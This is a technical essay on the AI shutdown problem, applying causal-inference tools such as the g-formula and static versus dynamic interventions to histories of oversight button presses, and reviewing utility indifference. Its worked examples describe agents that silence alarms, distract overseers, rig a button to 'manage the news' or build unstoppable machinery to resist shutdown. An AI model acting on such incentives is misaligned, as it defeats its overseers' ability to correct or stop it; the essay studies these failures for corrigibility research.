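# Shutdown counterfactuals over a whole history of oversight decisions: static interventions and dynamic regimes

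## The shutdown problem and histories of button presses

The shutdown problem is to design an artificial agent that stops when its overseer presses a shutdown button, does nothing to prevent or provoke the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) posed it as a small formal model of a broader property, and calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. By default, a goal-directed agent has a reason not to cooperate, because it will achieve more of almost any goal if it keeps running.

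Many proposed designs have the agent evaluate its plans under a supposition about the shutdown button, for instance that nobody will ever press it. Such a supposition is easy to state when there is only one chance to press the button. But an overseer who watches an agent for a week can press it at many moments, so the supposition has to specify a whole history of decisions. There are several ways to do this, and not all of them give the agent the same reasons to act.

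### The 2015 model

In the model, the agent takes a first action, and the programmers then either press the button or leave it alone. The agent observes which they did and takes a second action. A utility function scores each possible course of events, and the agent picks the actions with the highest expected score.

Two utility functions go into the design. The normal utility function, U_N, is the programmers' first attempt at writing down what they want done. It may contain mistakes, which is why they want a button at all. The shutdown utility function, U_S, rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into a single function U that meets five desiderata:

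1. If the programmers press the button, U gives the agent reason to shut down.
2. U gives the agent no reason to prevent the press.
3. U gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. U gives the agent reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise the agent maximizes U_N.

The obvious combination scores a run by U_N if the button stays unpressed and by U_S if somebody presses it. Soares and colleagues proved that this violates the second desideratum when the reward for shutting down is too low and the third when it is too high. For example, suppose a run without a press is worth 10 and the programmers will press with probability 0.5. The agent can distract them, which cuts the probability to 0.1 but reduces the value of a run without a press to 9. If shutting down is worth 0, leaving the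 programmers alone has an expected utility of 5 and distracting them has 8.1. If shutting down is worth 20, leaving them alone has an expected utility of 15. The agent can instead stage something alarming, which raises the probability of a press to 0.9, again reduces the value of a run without a press to 9, and has an expected utility of 18.9. With these numbers, leaving the programmers alone is better than both alternatives only if the shutdown reward is between 7.75 and 10.25.

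A programmer could aim for that window, but it moves. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that starts out indifferent to the button may later win the lottery and then have more to lose from a press. They examined utility indifference, a method that uses a compensating term to track such changes, and found that it also fell short of the five desiderata.

Later papers have kept or shortened the list. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) keeps all five requirements, including corrigibility in any new agents the system creates. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, keeps the first three and the demand for competence, and proves related results for a wider class of agents than expected-utility maximizers. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the ban on causing a button press, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might be right to invite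 shutdown. He also argues that the existing arguments for the problem's difficulty need substantial further assumptions before they support worries about existential risk. The designs can be assessed without settling how much the problem matters.

### Why suppose anything about the button

An agent has a reason to steer a variable only if its decision can influence that variable and its utility would change as a result. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) call such a reason an instrumental control incentive. They draw a decision problem as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, which shows where such an incentive can arise. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) tests the first condition by looking for a chain of arrows from the decision to the variable. If there is none, the decision cannot influence the variable.

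Suppose instead that the agent scores every plan in an imagined world where something it can't influence has already determined whether the button is pressed. The real programmers can still press the real button, but no plan can score higher by influencing it. With the numbers above and the button fixed as unpressed, leaving the programmers alone scores 10. The distraction and the alarming stunt score 9 each, because each loses a point and gains nothing in return.

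A counterfactual about the button is appealing because it removes the agent's motive to influence the press itself, but this benefit is fairly narrow. An action that scores well for another reason and happens to disable the button, such as cutting the power to a room to save electricity, keeps its full score. The agent also needs another part of its design to make it stop when the button is actually pressed.

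### Seeing a press and forcing one

An agent can interpret "Suppose the button stays unpressed" in two ways, which can lead to very different answers. It can suppose that it has learned that nobody pressed the button, or that something has forced the button to stay unpressed, whatever the overseer would have done.

*Identifying the consequences of dynamic treatment strategies* (Dawid and Didelez, 2010) explains the difference with the example of a statistician who has records of which patients a doctor treated. The doctor chose the treatments partly on private information missing from the records, so the statistician learns something about a patient's condition from the fact that the doctor treated that patient. She would not learn this if she had chosen the treatment herself. The outcomes of the patients the doctor treated may therefore be a poor guide to what would happen if the statistician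 gave everyone the treatment.

An overseer with a button resembles the doctor. Suppose that under some plan an agent running a warehouse damages the stock in 20 of every 100 runs, and that the overseer, who sees the damage, presses in 18 of those 20 and never otherwise. The button then stays unpressed in 82 runs, and only 2 of them involve damage. Learning that nobody pressed brings the probability of damage down to about 2.4%. Jamming the button so that nobody can press it leaves the probability at 20%, since the damage comes first and the jam does nothing to prevent it. In symbols, with B = 0 for an unpressed button:

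Pr(damage | B = 0) ≈ 0.024

Pr(damage | do(B = 0)) = 0.20

The first line conditions on the event. The second uses do(B = b), which means forcing B to take the value b from outside. Everitt and colleagues define this formally using a causal model, which has one function for each variable that computes it from its causes. The intervention do(B = b) replaces the function for B with the constant b and leaves every other function unchanged, so the press no longer depends on its causes but still has its effects.

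An agent that conditions on the button not being pressed will rate highly any plan under which bad outcomes coincide with presses, because conditioning excludes those outcomes from its evaluation. Soares and colleagues traced one failure of their compensated design to this problem. They suggested that counterfactual reasoning might fix it and left the details to future work.

### From one press to a history

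The 2015 model allows one press at one moment. Soares and colleagues noted that an agent with many actions and observations would need a correction for every partial history, but they set that complication aside. It is hard to ignore for agents that work through long tasks. *ShutdownMod* (2026), for example, turns existing benchmarks into shutdown tests and issues the shutdown request at different points in an interaction. Timing also affects the agent's motives. One of Thornley's theorems shows that more patient agents will accept a greater loss at an early step to prevent or cause a press at a later one.

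Some notation makes the longer case manageable. Let time run in steps t = 1, 2, ..., T.

- A_t is the agent's action at time t.
- L_t is the record at time t: whatever an observer can see, including signs of the agent's behaviour such as an alarm.
- B_t is the press decision at time t, 1 if the overseer presses and 0 if not. The sequence B_1, ..., B_T is the oversight history.
- π is the agent's plan, its rule for choosing each action from what it has seen so far.
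- g is a rule for setting the presses.
- U is the utility of the whole run.

Within each step, the agent acts, the record forms, and then the overseer decides whether to press the button. Much of the relevant theory comes from medicine, where texts write A for the treatment and usually Y for the outcome. In the shutdown setting, the treatment is the button press, written B, and A is the agent's action, so the two notations are easy to confuse. The overseer corresponds to the doctor, and the record to the patient's chart.

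With two options at each step, there are 2^T possible oversight histories. Arkhangelsky and Imbens (2023), in *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data*, make the same count for a treatment that can switch on and off over T periods: each unit has, in each period, 2^T potential outcomes, one for every sequence of treatments. If the first press ends the run, only T + 1 histories remain, one for each step at which the overseer could press and one for never pressing. Economists meet this case when a state adopts a law and never repeals it, and *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption* (2018) has T + 1 treatment levels, one for each adoption date and one for never adopting. For ten steps, the two counts are 1,024 and 11. A pause button, which the overseer can press, release and press again, allows all 2^T histories.

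### Four ways to settle the presses

A static intervention sets every press decision to a value chosen in advance, whatever happens during the run. For example, it might keep the button unpressed at all T steps. *Hypothetical estimands in clinical trials* (Olarte Parra, Daniel and Bartlett, 2021) discusses a similar case in medicine. Some diabetes trials allow patients to take insulin as rescue medication, and researchers may ask how the patients would have fared if they had been prevented from using it throughout. Preventing its use throughout is also a static intervention. "Press at every second step" is static too, even though the overseer must remember the last press to follow it, because nothing in the record can change the later decisions.

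A dynamic regime sets each press by a rule that depends on the record so far, such as "press if and only if the alarm sounds". The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) gives the example of starting HIV treatment once a patient's CD4 count, a measure of immune health, has fallen low. Different patients following this rule start at different times, so no fixed sequence of treatments can express it. There are also many more such rules than sequences. With three steps and an alarm that is either on or off, the alarm can have 2 possible histories by the first decision, 4 by the second and 8 by the third. A rule must specify "press" or "don't press" for each of these 14 histories, which gives 2^14 = 16,384 rules, of which 8 are static. In a causal model, a dynamic regime is what Everitt and colleagues call a soft intervention, because it replaces the function that determines the press with a new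 one that may still take other variables as inputs.

A stochastic intervention draws each press from a chosen probability distribution. The distribution can ignore the record, as in "at every step, press with probability 0.01", or depend on it, as in "if the alarm sounds, press with probability 0.9". *gfoRmula* (2019), which describes a software package for such analyses, therefore classifies interventions both as deterministic or random and as static or dynamic. One can also picture a stochastic intervention as a lottery over deterministic rules, as in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions* (2017).

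The natural course is what happens without intervention, such as when the overseer presses the button whenever she sees fit. She may respond to what she sees, as in a dynamic regime, but she may also respond to things that no record contains, as the doctor did. *Studying continuous, time-varying, and/or complex exposures using longitudinal modified treatment policies* (Hoffman, Salazar-Barreto and colleagues, 2023) describes interventions whose rules depend on the "natural value of treatment", which is the value the treatment would take at time t if the intervention stopped just before t. A shutdown version would let the overseer decide at each step whether to press and then cancel half of her presses at random.

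Doctors compare treatment regimes in order to adopt one. Dawid and Didelez expect static strategies to be of little interest for that purpose, since good treatment responds to how the patient is doing. A shutdown design instead uses a regime to remove the agent's motive for influencing button presses. The regime appears only in the agent's evaluation of its plans, so nobody ever needs to carry it out.

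The phrase "settled from outside" is ambiguous here. A static intervention settles the presses themselves, so the agent weighs a reckless plan as though no overseer would ever react to it. A dynamic regime settles only the rule for pressing the button given the record. The imagined overseer does react, but the agent can change the presses by changing the record, for instance by muffling the alarm. A stochastic intervention can be of either kind, depending on whether its probabilities respond to the record. The natural course leaves the agent's original incentives unchanged. Which of these should the agent use to compare plans π?

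## The g-formula and the conditions it needs

Answering that takes a way to calculate what a plan would be worth if a given rule determined the presses. Epidemiologists have had one since 1986, when James Robins published *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies*. Robins was a physician who regularly had to say, in workers' compensation cases, whether chemicals had probably caused a worker's death or illness. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (Richardson and Rotnitzky, 2014) traces his interest in causation to those cases. Workers in poor health tend to leave their jobs, which ends their exposure, so health affects later exposure while earlier exposure affects health. Robins showed that the standard statistical analyses could then underestimate the harm, whether or not they adjusted for who had left.

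A pause button creates the same loop, because an alarm prompts the overseer to pause the agent and the pause affects which alarms sound later. Robins described his theory as extending earlier work on one-off treatments to treatments, outcomes and other variables that change over time. We need the same extension to go from analysing one press of the button to analysing a history of presses.

### Deriving the formula

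Start with the natural course, in which the overseer presses whenever she sees fit. A run unfolds in the order A_1, L_1, B_1, A_2, L_2, B_2 and so on. The probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of its events, each given everything that came before it. Writing "past" for everything earlier in the run, and multiplying over the steps t = 1, ..., T:

Pr(run) = ∏_t π(a_t | past) × P(l_t | past) × P(b_t | past)

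The first factor is the agent's plan, the second is how the world responds, and the third is how the overseer decides.

An intervention on the button replaces the third factor and leaves the other two alone. If the regime g sets the press to b_t with probability g(b_t | past), each run's probability becomes the product of π, P and g. Multiplying it by the run's utility and adding up over all possible runs gives the value of plan π under regime g:

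V(π, g) = Σ_runs U(run) × ∏_t π(a_t | past) × P(l_t | past) × g(b_t | past)

This is the g-formula, written for an agent with a plan. The medical version has factors only for the records and the treatments. If the utility also depends on something that happens after the last press, U(run) is the average utility of runs with that history.

All four ways of settling the presses are choices of the last factor, g. For a static intervention, g is 1 for the value chosen in advance and 0 for the other, so only runs with the chosen oversight history stay in the sum. For a dynamic regime, g is also 1 or 0, but the record determines which value gets the 1. For a stochastic intervention, g can assign any probabilities. For the natural course, g is the overseer's own P(b_t | past), and the formula then gives the ordinary average utility of the runs, as *Causal Inference* points out.

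The static intervention do(B = 0) drops the overseer's factor P(b_t = 0 | past) from the product, whereas conditioning on the button never being pressed keeps that factor and then divides by the total probability that nobody presses.

The formula can be used without listing every run, because Dawid and Didelez show that a backward calculation gives the same result. In the shutdown setting, the calculation starts with the utility of each complete run, averages over the last press using g, then over the last record using P, then over the last action using π, and repeats this for each earlier step. Decision theorists call this backward induction. An agent looking for the best plan can take the maximum over its own actions instead of averaging over them, while g stays fixed.

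### Careful, reckless or hidden

Suppose a warehouse agent's overseer presses the button if and only if an alarm sounds, and a press makes the run worth 0. The agent has three plans.

- **Careful.** The alarm sounds with probability 0.1. The run is worth 8 if nobody presses.
- **Reckless.** The agent looks for short cuts through areas where people work. With probability 0.5 it finds one and sets off the alarm. If nobody presses, the run is worth 10 without a short cut and 20 with one.
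- **Hide.** The agent behaves recklessly but silences the alarm first, which costs 1.

The utility function counts the goods that the agent moves and leaves out the danger to the staff.

| Plan | Never pressed (static) | Press if and only if the alarm sounds (dynamic) | Conditioning on no press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 8 | 7.2 | 8 |
| Reckless | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Hide | 14 | 14 | 14 |

The columns differ in the reckless row. With the button fixed as unpressed, the plan is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15. Under "press if and only if the alarm sounds", the half of the runs with an alarm are worth 0, so the plan is worth 5. Conditioning on no press drops the runs with an alarm and averages the rest, which gives 10.

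An agent that uses the static column has no reason to hide, since silencing the alarm lowers its score by a point and gains it nothing. It also has no reason to be careful. It scores the reckless plan at 15 and the careful one at 8, because in the world it imagines an alarm never leads to a press. Under the dynamic regime, it has a reason to do both. The careful plan now scores 7.2 and the reckless plan 5, but hiding scores higher than either. If the agent couldn't reach the alarm, hiding would not be an option and the dynamic regime would favour the careful plan. Conditioning ranks hiding first and the careful plan last, so it does badly on both counts here.

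The dynamic regime in this table copies what the real overseer does, so it gives the agent the same incentives as the natural course. A designer could pick another rule, such as one that ties the imagined presses to a different sensor.

### Defining a value and learning it

The table takes every probability as known. Defining V(π, g) requires a causal model that specifies what would happen after any sequence of presses, including sequences no overseer would produce. For example, the reckless plan has a never-pressed value of 15 even though the real overseer never lets an alarm pass without pressing the button. An agent with a complete and correct causal model can calculate this number without data about overseers.

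An agent that learns its model from logs of past oversight has a harder task, as do designers who want to check the agent's valuations against such logs. They face the problem of identification, which is to work out the value from the distribution of the observed data and whatever assumptions they are willing to make. Dawid and Didelez first show how to evaluate a regime from its ingredients and then ask where the ingredients come from. In the shutdown setting, two of the three ingredients are easy to get, since π comes from the agent's program and the designers chose g. The third is P(l_t | past), including the final outcome, and the logs have data on it only from runs in which the overseer made the decisions.

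One can compute the g-formula from observed frequencies whenever the logs contain the cases it requires, but the result need not be the value of anything the agent or its designers care about. It equals V(π, g) under three conditions.

### Consistency, sequential ignorability and positivity

For a fixed agent plan, U^g is the utility a run would have if its presses followed the regime g. If g is deterministic, g_t(past) is the press decision it requires at step t. ⊥ means "is independent of".

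**Consistency.** If B_t = g_t(past) at every step t, then U = U^g.

**Sequential ignorability.** At every step t, U^g ⊥ B_t | past, among runs whose earlier presses agree with g.

**Positivity.** If a past can occur under π and g, and g(b_t | past) > 0, then P(b_t | past) > 0.

Consistency requires that when the overseer happens to do exactly what the regime requires, the outcome is the one the regime would have produced. This can fail if forcing the button's state has side effects. Suppose the only way to guarantee an unpressed button is to disconnect it, and the agent notices and changes its behaviour. Runs in which the overseer merely chose not to press then don't reliably show what would happen with the button disconnected. Dawid and Didelez give a similar example from education. Extra home tutoring that an experimenter imposes on a family brings different expectations from tutoring that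 the pupil asked for, so the two may have different results.

Sequential ignorability concerns the overseer's reasons for pressing or refraining. Among runs with the same log so far, those in which she presses must not differ systematically from those in which she refrains in how they would go under the regime. Robins pictured a long study as a set of small, nested randomised trials. In the simplest case, with a yes-or-no treatment at two times and a yes-or-no measurement in between, Richardson and Rotnitzky count five such trials, one at the start and one for each of the four histories a patient can have by the second decision. Other names for the condition include "no unmeasured confounding" and, in *Causal Inference*, "sequential exchangeability".

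Positivity requires the logs to contain every decision the regime calls for, in every situation where the regime calls for it. The logs don't need to contain decisions the regime would never make.

Dawid and Didelez do without hypothetical quantities such as U^g. They introduce a label σ for whatever is settling the decisions, which here is either the overseer (σ = o) or the regime (σ = g), and require what they call stability:

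P(l_t | past; σ = g) = P(l_t | past; σ = o)

Stability means that, given the same past, what happens next has the same distribution whether the overseer or the regime chose the presses. The final outcome counts as one more record. Stability covers what consistency and ignorability cover in Robins's approach, and together with positivity it lets us use observed frequencies in the formula.

They also give two situations in which stability holds despite hidden variables, provided that it would hold if the log included them. In the first, the hidden variables don't influence the decisions beyond what the log already shows. In the second, they may influence the decisions but don't affect what happens afterwards, and a stronger form of positivity also holds. An example of the second is an overseer who presses more often when she is tired, where her tiredness is unrelated to how the run would go.

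If nobody has ever run a plan, the agent's actions must also meet their own versions of the three conditions. The examples below avoid this requirement by assuming that the logs contain many runs of every plan.

*Causal Inference* has a made-up trial that shows how the formula performs when all three conditions hold. It follows 32,000 people with HIV who may receive treatment at two times. A coin toss decides the first treatment, and the chance of the second depends on the CD4 count measured in between. Treatment has no effect on anyone's final health score. Even so, people treated both times average 54.7 and people treated neither time average 68. Comparing people with the same CD4 count does not solve the problem: the averages are 76 against 84 for high counts and 44 against 52 for low ones. The g-formula weights each CD4 group by how common it is after the first treatment decision in question:

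Never treat: 0.25 × 84 + 0.75 × 52 = 60

Always treat: 0.50 × 76 + 0.50 × 44 = 60

Both the weights and the averages change with the first treatment, and the changes cancel exactly. With many variables, analysts have to estimate the weights and averages using statistical models, and Richardson and Rotnitzky explain that ordinary models generally can't reproduce such a cancellation. With enough data, the estimated formula will then show an effect where there is none, which they call the null paradox. An agent that has learned such a model could treat presses as important to its goal when they have no effect on it.

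### An alarm that always brings a press

The warehouse overseer presses whenever the alarm sounds, so the combination "alarm but no press" never appears in her logs. The never-pressed value of the reckless plan depends on this combination for half its weight. Suppose that all anyone knows about the missing case is that utility lies between 0 and 100. The value then lies between

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 and 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 55.

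The true value is 15, but more logs from the same overseer would never narrow the range. For the careful plan, the range runs from 7.2 to 17.2. The hiding plan never sets off the alarm, so the logs determine that its value is exactly 14. An agent that had to learn from these logs couldn't tell whether hiding was better or worse than either alternative, even though the static intervention was meant to make hiding unattractive. Richardson and Rotnitzky believe that Robins was first to derive ranges of this kind for effects defined by potential outcomes, in 1989, for trials in which some patients don't take their assigned treatment.

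"Press if and only if the alarm sounds" avoids this problem because it calls only for decisions that the overseer actually makes. Calculated from the logs, the reckless plan's value under this regime is 5. A dynamic regime has this advantage only if it stays close to what overseers do. "Press at every second alarm" is also dynamic, and "press with probability 0.9 when the alarm sounds" is stochastic, but both sometimes call for not pressing after an alarm, which is the case missing from the logs.

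The natural course always satisfies positivity, because it only calls for decisions that the overseer has some chance of making. We can estimate its value by averaging the logged runs, without assuming anything about why the overseer pressed.

The overseer could fill the gap in the logs by ignoring some alarms at random, say one in twenty. In 1,000 reckless runs, the alarm would sound about 500 times, and about 25 of those runs would continue. These runs would give only a rough estimate of what an unanswered alarm is worth to the agent, and in each one the agent would keep driving through areas where people work. No sensible overseer would agree to this for more serious dangers.

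Positivity is harder to satisfy when there are several decisions about whether to press the shutdown button, because the logs must cover whole sequences of decisions. *Nonparametric Causal Effects Based on Longitudinal Modified Treatment Policies* (2024) notes that measuring an exposure at several times worsens positivity violations, and lists dynamic regimes and stochastic interventions among the alternatives to static interventions.

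### An overseer who knows more than the log shows

Now suppose an agent's work has a hidden flaw with probability 0.5. A run is worth 10 if there is no flaw and nobody presses, and 0 otherwise. The overseer presses with probability 0.9 if the flaw is present and 0.1 if it isn't. The log records the presses and the outcomes, but not whether the flaw was present.

Of 1,000 runs, 500 have the flaw. The overseer misses it in 50 of them and leaves 450 of the 500 sound runs alone, so the button stays unpressed in 500 runs. The 450 sound ones are worth 10 each and the 50 flawed ones are worth 0, so their average is 9. If the button were forced to stay unpressed in every run, all 500 flawed runs would continue and the average would be 5. The log holds nothing to adjust for, so the g-formula reduces to the average over unpressed runs and gives 9.

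Positivity holds in this example, as the overseer sometimes presses and sometimes doesn't, but ignorability fails because her decision carries information about how the run would have gone. If she noted the flaw in the record before deciding, the formula would average over flawed and sound runs in their true proportions and give 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

No test on these logs could detect the error. If another overseer decided by tossing a coin, and her agent's work had the flaw in only one run in ten, her logs would look the same, with half the runs pressed and nine in ten of the others worth 10. For that agent, 9 would be the right answer. Dawid and Didelez point out more generally that stability relates different regimes to one another, so data from a single regime can never establish it.

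Medical researchers face a similar problem when patients drop out of a study, because those who leave often differ from the others in how ill they are. Richardson and Rotnitzky credit Robins with the idea of treating dropout as another treatment and estimating the outcome under the static regime "never censored", where censoring means losing sight of a patient. A shutdown censors a run in much the same way, and the outcome under "never pressed" is what all the runs would have been worth if none had stopped early. The average over the runs that did continue is a reliable estimate of this only if the overseer stopped runs for reasons unrelated to their prospects, which would be unusual.

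Designers can ensure ignorability by letting a program that reads only the log decide when to press the button. Such a program can't respond to a flaw that the log doesn't show. But if it follows a fixed rule, such as pressing at every alarm, the logs cover that rule and few others, so positivity is again a problem. A program that decides at random whether to press, with probabilities that depend on the log and are never 0 or 1, satisfies both conditions. Statisticians call this design a sequentially randomised trial. *Estimation of Effects of Sequential Treatments by Reparameterizing Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2013) states ignorability as a condition on a causal diagram, which any sequentially randomised trial meets: given the past, each treatment decision must have no remaining link to any hidden variable that influences it.

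### When the logs reveal only the static value

Sequential ignorability is defined for a particular regime, so it can hold for one regime and fail for another in the same logs. Suppose the warehouse has faulty wiring that acts up in half of all runs. When it does, the lights flicker and make the overseer nervous, which raises the chance that she presses at the first opportunity from 0.1 to 0.9. The wiring fault also turns on a warning lamp later in the run. The lamp is a false alarm and affects the outcome only by influencing whether she presses at the second opportunity. She sometimes presses then and sometimes doesn't, whether or not the lamp is on. A run is worth 10 if she never presses and 0 otherwise. The log records the lamp but not the flickering.

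Under "never press", every run would be worth 10, with or without bad wiring, so the overseer's first decision carries no information about the result. In the logs, runs without either press are worth 10 whether or not the lamp came on. The g-formula therefore gives 10, which is correct.

The regime "press if and only if the warning lamp is on" leaves the button alone at the first opportunity, because the lamp hasn't come on yet. The bad wiring then turns on the lamp in half the runs, and the true value is 5. To get this from the logs, the formula needs to know how often the lamp comes on when nobody has pressed at the first opportunity. But most of the runs with bad wiring had a press there. Among those that didn't, the share with the lamp on is

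(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.1,

so the formula gives 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Under this regime, the result depends on the lamp, the lamp depends on the wiring, and the wiring influenced the first press. Ignorability therefore fails for the dynamic regime while it holds for the static one.

The pattern comes from *Causal Inference*, where an unrecorded clinic visit is the hidden cause of both a patient's first treatment and a later CD4 measurement. Ignorability can thus favour static interventions, just as positivity favoured dynamic ones in the alarm example. To choose the framing that is easier to learn, a designer would first have to look at the overseer's habits.

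Robins had met the same structure in 1987, in a study of rubber workers who breathed formaldehyde, which irritates the eyes. Richardson and Rotnitzky redraw it as a modern causal diagram. Nobody had recorded eye sensitivity, but workers who had it could choose a job without formaldehyde when hired and were also more likely to leave the company later. Current employment influenced survival only through later exposure, although unrecorded lung cancer could cause both death and loss of employment. For a fixed exposure history, the g-formula gives the right distribution of survival, even though neither of the two distributions it combines has a causal meaning by itself. For instance, the share still employed among workers with a given first exposure differs from the share that would still be employed if everyone had that exposure. Dawid and Didelez work through a related diagram and find that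 the formula gives the right answer only for strategies whose second decision ignores the measurement taken between the two decisions.

The formula can also get the static value wrong if the record affects the outcome directly. Suppose the warning lamp makes the agent slow down, so that an unpressed run with the lamp on is worth 6. The true value of "never press" is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8, but the formula gives 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6 because it still underestimates how often the lamp comes on. The same error occurs if the lamp has no effect on the work but the utility function penalises warnings. Dawid and Didelez point out that when stability fails, the formula may still be right for the final outcome but leave the expected loss unknown if the loss also depends on intermediate variables.

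An algorithm can settle such cases for someone willing to draw the full causal diagram, including hidden variables. *Identifying Dynamic Sequential Plans* (2012) shows how to use existing algorithms for causal effects to express the outcome of a dynamic plan in terms of the observed distribution. Richardson and Rotnitzky report that complete algorithms exist for both static and dynamic regimes, so if such an algorithm finds no formula, the diagram and the data do not determine the answer. Drawing the diagram is difficult because it has to include whatever made the overseer nervous.

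## Conditioning on an unpressed button: utility indifference

The agent in the 2015 model doesn't need logs because it already knows how likely each observation is after each of its actions. The model's compensated design still failed, partly because the agent conditioned on the button being unpressed instead of treating it as forced to stay unpressed.

The design is a form of utility indifference, which compensates an agent for a press so that it expects the same utility with or without one. The idea is Stuart Armstrong's. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes his report as the first technical proposal for solving any part of the corrigibility problem. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, a_1 is the agent's first action and the utility of a run is

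U = U_N if the button stays unpressed

U = U_S + f(a_1) if somebody presses it

f(a_1) = E[U_N | unpressed; a_1] − E[U_S | pressed; a_1]

The first term of f gives the agent what it would have expected from a run without a press, and the second subtracts what it expects to get from shutting down. In the earlier example, leaving the programmers alone is worth 10 without a press and shutting down is worth 0, so f is 10 and the run is worth 10 whether or not the button is pressed. Distracting them is worth 9 in both cases, so the agent leaves them alone. Raising the shutdown reward to 20 doesn't change this, because f falls to −10. The designers therefore no longer have to set the shutdown reward within a narrow range.

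Soares and colleagues proved several things about this agent. It does shut down after a press, since f depends only on the first action and can't affect the choice of the second. Before it knows whether anyone will press, it values its first action at

E[U; a_1] = E[U_N | unpressed; a_1]

because f makes the average over pressed runs equal to the average over unpressed ones. Their Theorem 4 follows: the agent won't accept any loss on the right-hand side, however small, just to change the probability of a press. Theorem 5 restates the result in terms of behaviour. Until it observes the button, the agent acts exactly like a U_N-maximiser that believes nobody will press. Its actual beliefs can be perfectly accurate, and it may know that a press is almost certain.

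### The coin and the arm

The right-hand side of that equation is a conditional expectation, which an agent can raise without making anything better. Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can either watch the toss or first build an arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

If the agent only watches, an unpressed button is no evidence about the coin, and the expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so conditional on an unpressed button, the expected utility is 10. The coin still lands tails half the time, but f gives the agent 10 in those runs too.

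| First action | Conditioning on no press | Forcing the button to stay unpressed |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the coin | 5 | 5 |
| Build an arm that presses on tails | 10 | 5 |
| Leave in place an arm that presses on heads | 0 | 5 |

The last column uses do(B = 0), which cuts the link from the coin to the button, so the chance of heads is one half whatever the agent builds. The agent creates this link itself, whereas in the hidden-flaw example a similar link between presses and outcomes came from the overseer's private knowledge. Even if the coin were recorded, logs of runs with the arm would not be enough to recover the right answer, because the button is always pressed after tails in those runs and positivity therefore fails.

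Soares and colleagues call the agent's motive an incentive to "manage the news". The agent can do this without access to the button. It could commit itself to doing something destructive whenever its plans go badly, so that the programmers press the button in exactly those cases. The preferred outcome can also be as unlikely as you like, which makes wild gambles attractive.

When presses follow good news, the agent has the opposite incentive. It would dismantle the arm that presses the button on heads. Conditioning gave the warehouse agent the same kind of motive to silence the alarm, because its overseer pressed the button exactly when the agent had found a lucrative short cut.

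Fixing the probability of a press doesn't help if the agent still conditions on whether the button is pressed. Arbital considers an agent that always gives weight 0.75 to E[U_N | unpressed] and 0.25 to E[U_S | pressed]. In its example, an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting Earth, which is terrible under U_N. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid strikes. The unpressed term then covers only cases where the asteroid misses, so the plan scores well. Under the stochastic intervention "press with probability 0.25", the asteroid would have a 99% chance of striking in both terms, so fixing the weights is not equivalent to that intervention.

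### Unstoppable machinery

Theorem 6 concerns a different failure. Suppose the agent runs a construction project and must write software for the heavy machinery. Software that responds to stop commands takes slightly longer to write, so the project is worth 99.9 under U_N instead of 100. If the button is pressed, stoppable machinery is worth 0 under U_S and unstoppable machinery −1,000.

For the unstoppable machinery, f is 100 − (−1,000) = 1,100, so a run with a press is worth −1,000 + 1,100 = 100. The stoppable machinery is worth 99.9 with or without a press. The agent chooses the unstoppable kind, and would do so however small the saving and however large the damage, because the compensation cancels any loss under U_S.

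Arbital draws the lesson "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". It credits Yudkowsky and Fallenstein with the objection to Armstrong's original proposal. When the agent makes a sequence of choices, that proposal faces a dilemma. If the compensation changes over time, the agent may disapprove of the amount its future self will use. If the agent anticipates those changes, it expects extra compensation for anything that would make shutdown go badly, so it has no reason to keep its own shutdown function.

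The two failures need different remedies. Replacing the conditional expectation of U_N with an interventional one makes the arm worthless, but it doesn't solve the problem with successors, since 100 is still more than 99.9. Soares and colleagues thought this problem was the harder one because it comes from the balancing itself.

### The repair with interventions

Soares wrote down a repair in a 2014 forum thread about the paper, tidying up suggestions from readers. A comment on Wentworth and Lorell's *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (2024) reproduces it:

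U = U_N + E[U_S | do(press)] if the button stays unpressed

U = U_S + E[U_N | do(no press)] if somebody presses it

Both cases add a U_N term and a U_S term. One term is the utility the agent actually gets, and the other is the utility it would have expected if something had set the button the other way.

Whether this removes the incentive to build the arm depends on what the agent knows when it calculates the expectation. Suppose U_S is 0 in every case. With the arm, heads gives 10, while tails leads to a press and the agent receives E[U_N | do(no press)]. If the agent calculates that expectation knowing that the coin landed tails, it is 0, and building the arm is worth 5, the same as watching. If the agent calculates it as of the moment before the toss, it is 5, and building the arm is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. The readers' suggestions used the actual observation. Soares's fuller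 statement of the formula, later in the thread, used the agent's model from before the observation, which leaves half of the unwanted incentive.

A simpler approach is to apply the intervention when scoring the first action:

score(a_1) = E[U_N | do(no press); a_1] + E[U_S | do(press); a_1]

The agent now values building the arm and watching the coin equally, so any drawback to building the arm makes watching better. The reason, given in a reply in the discussion of *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, is that managing the news requires a mechanism that would cause a press, and an agent that reasons with do() acts as though no such mechanism exists.

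This score also gives the agent a reason to build stoppable machinery, which scores 99.9, while unstoppable machinery scores 100 − 1,000 = −900. But the agent now trades one utility function against the other, so it would build the unstoppable machinery if that were worth an extra 2,000 under U_N. The designers have to set the scale of U_S high enough to prevent this without making the agent neglect its work.

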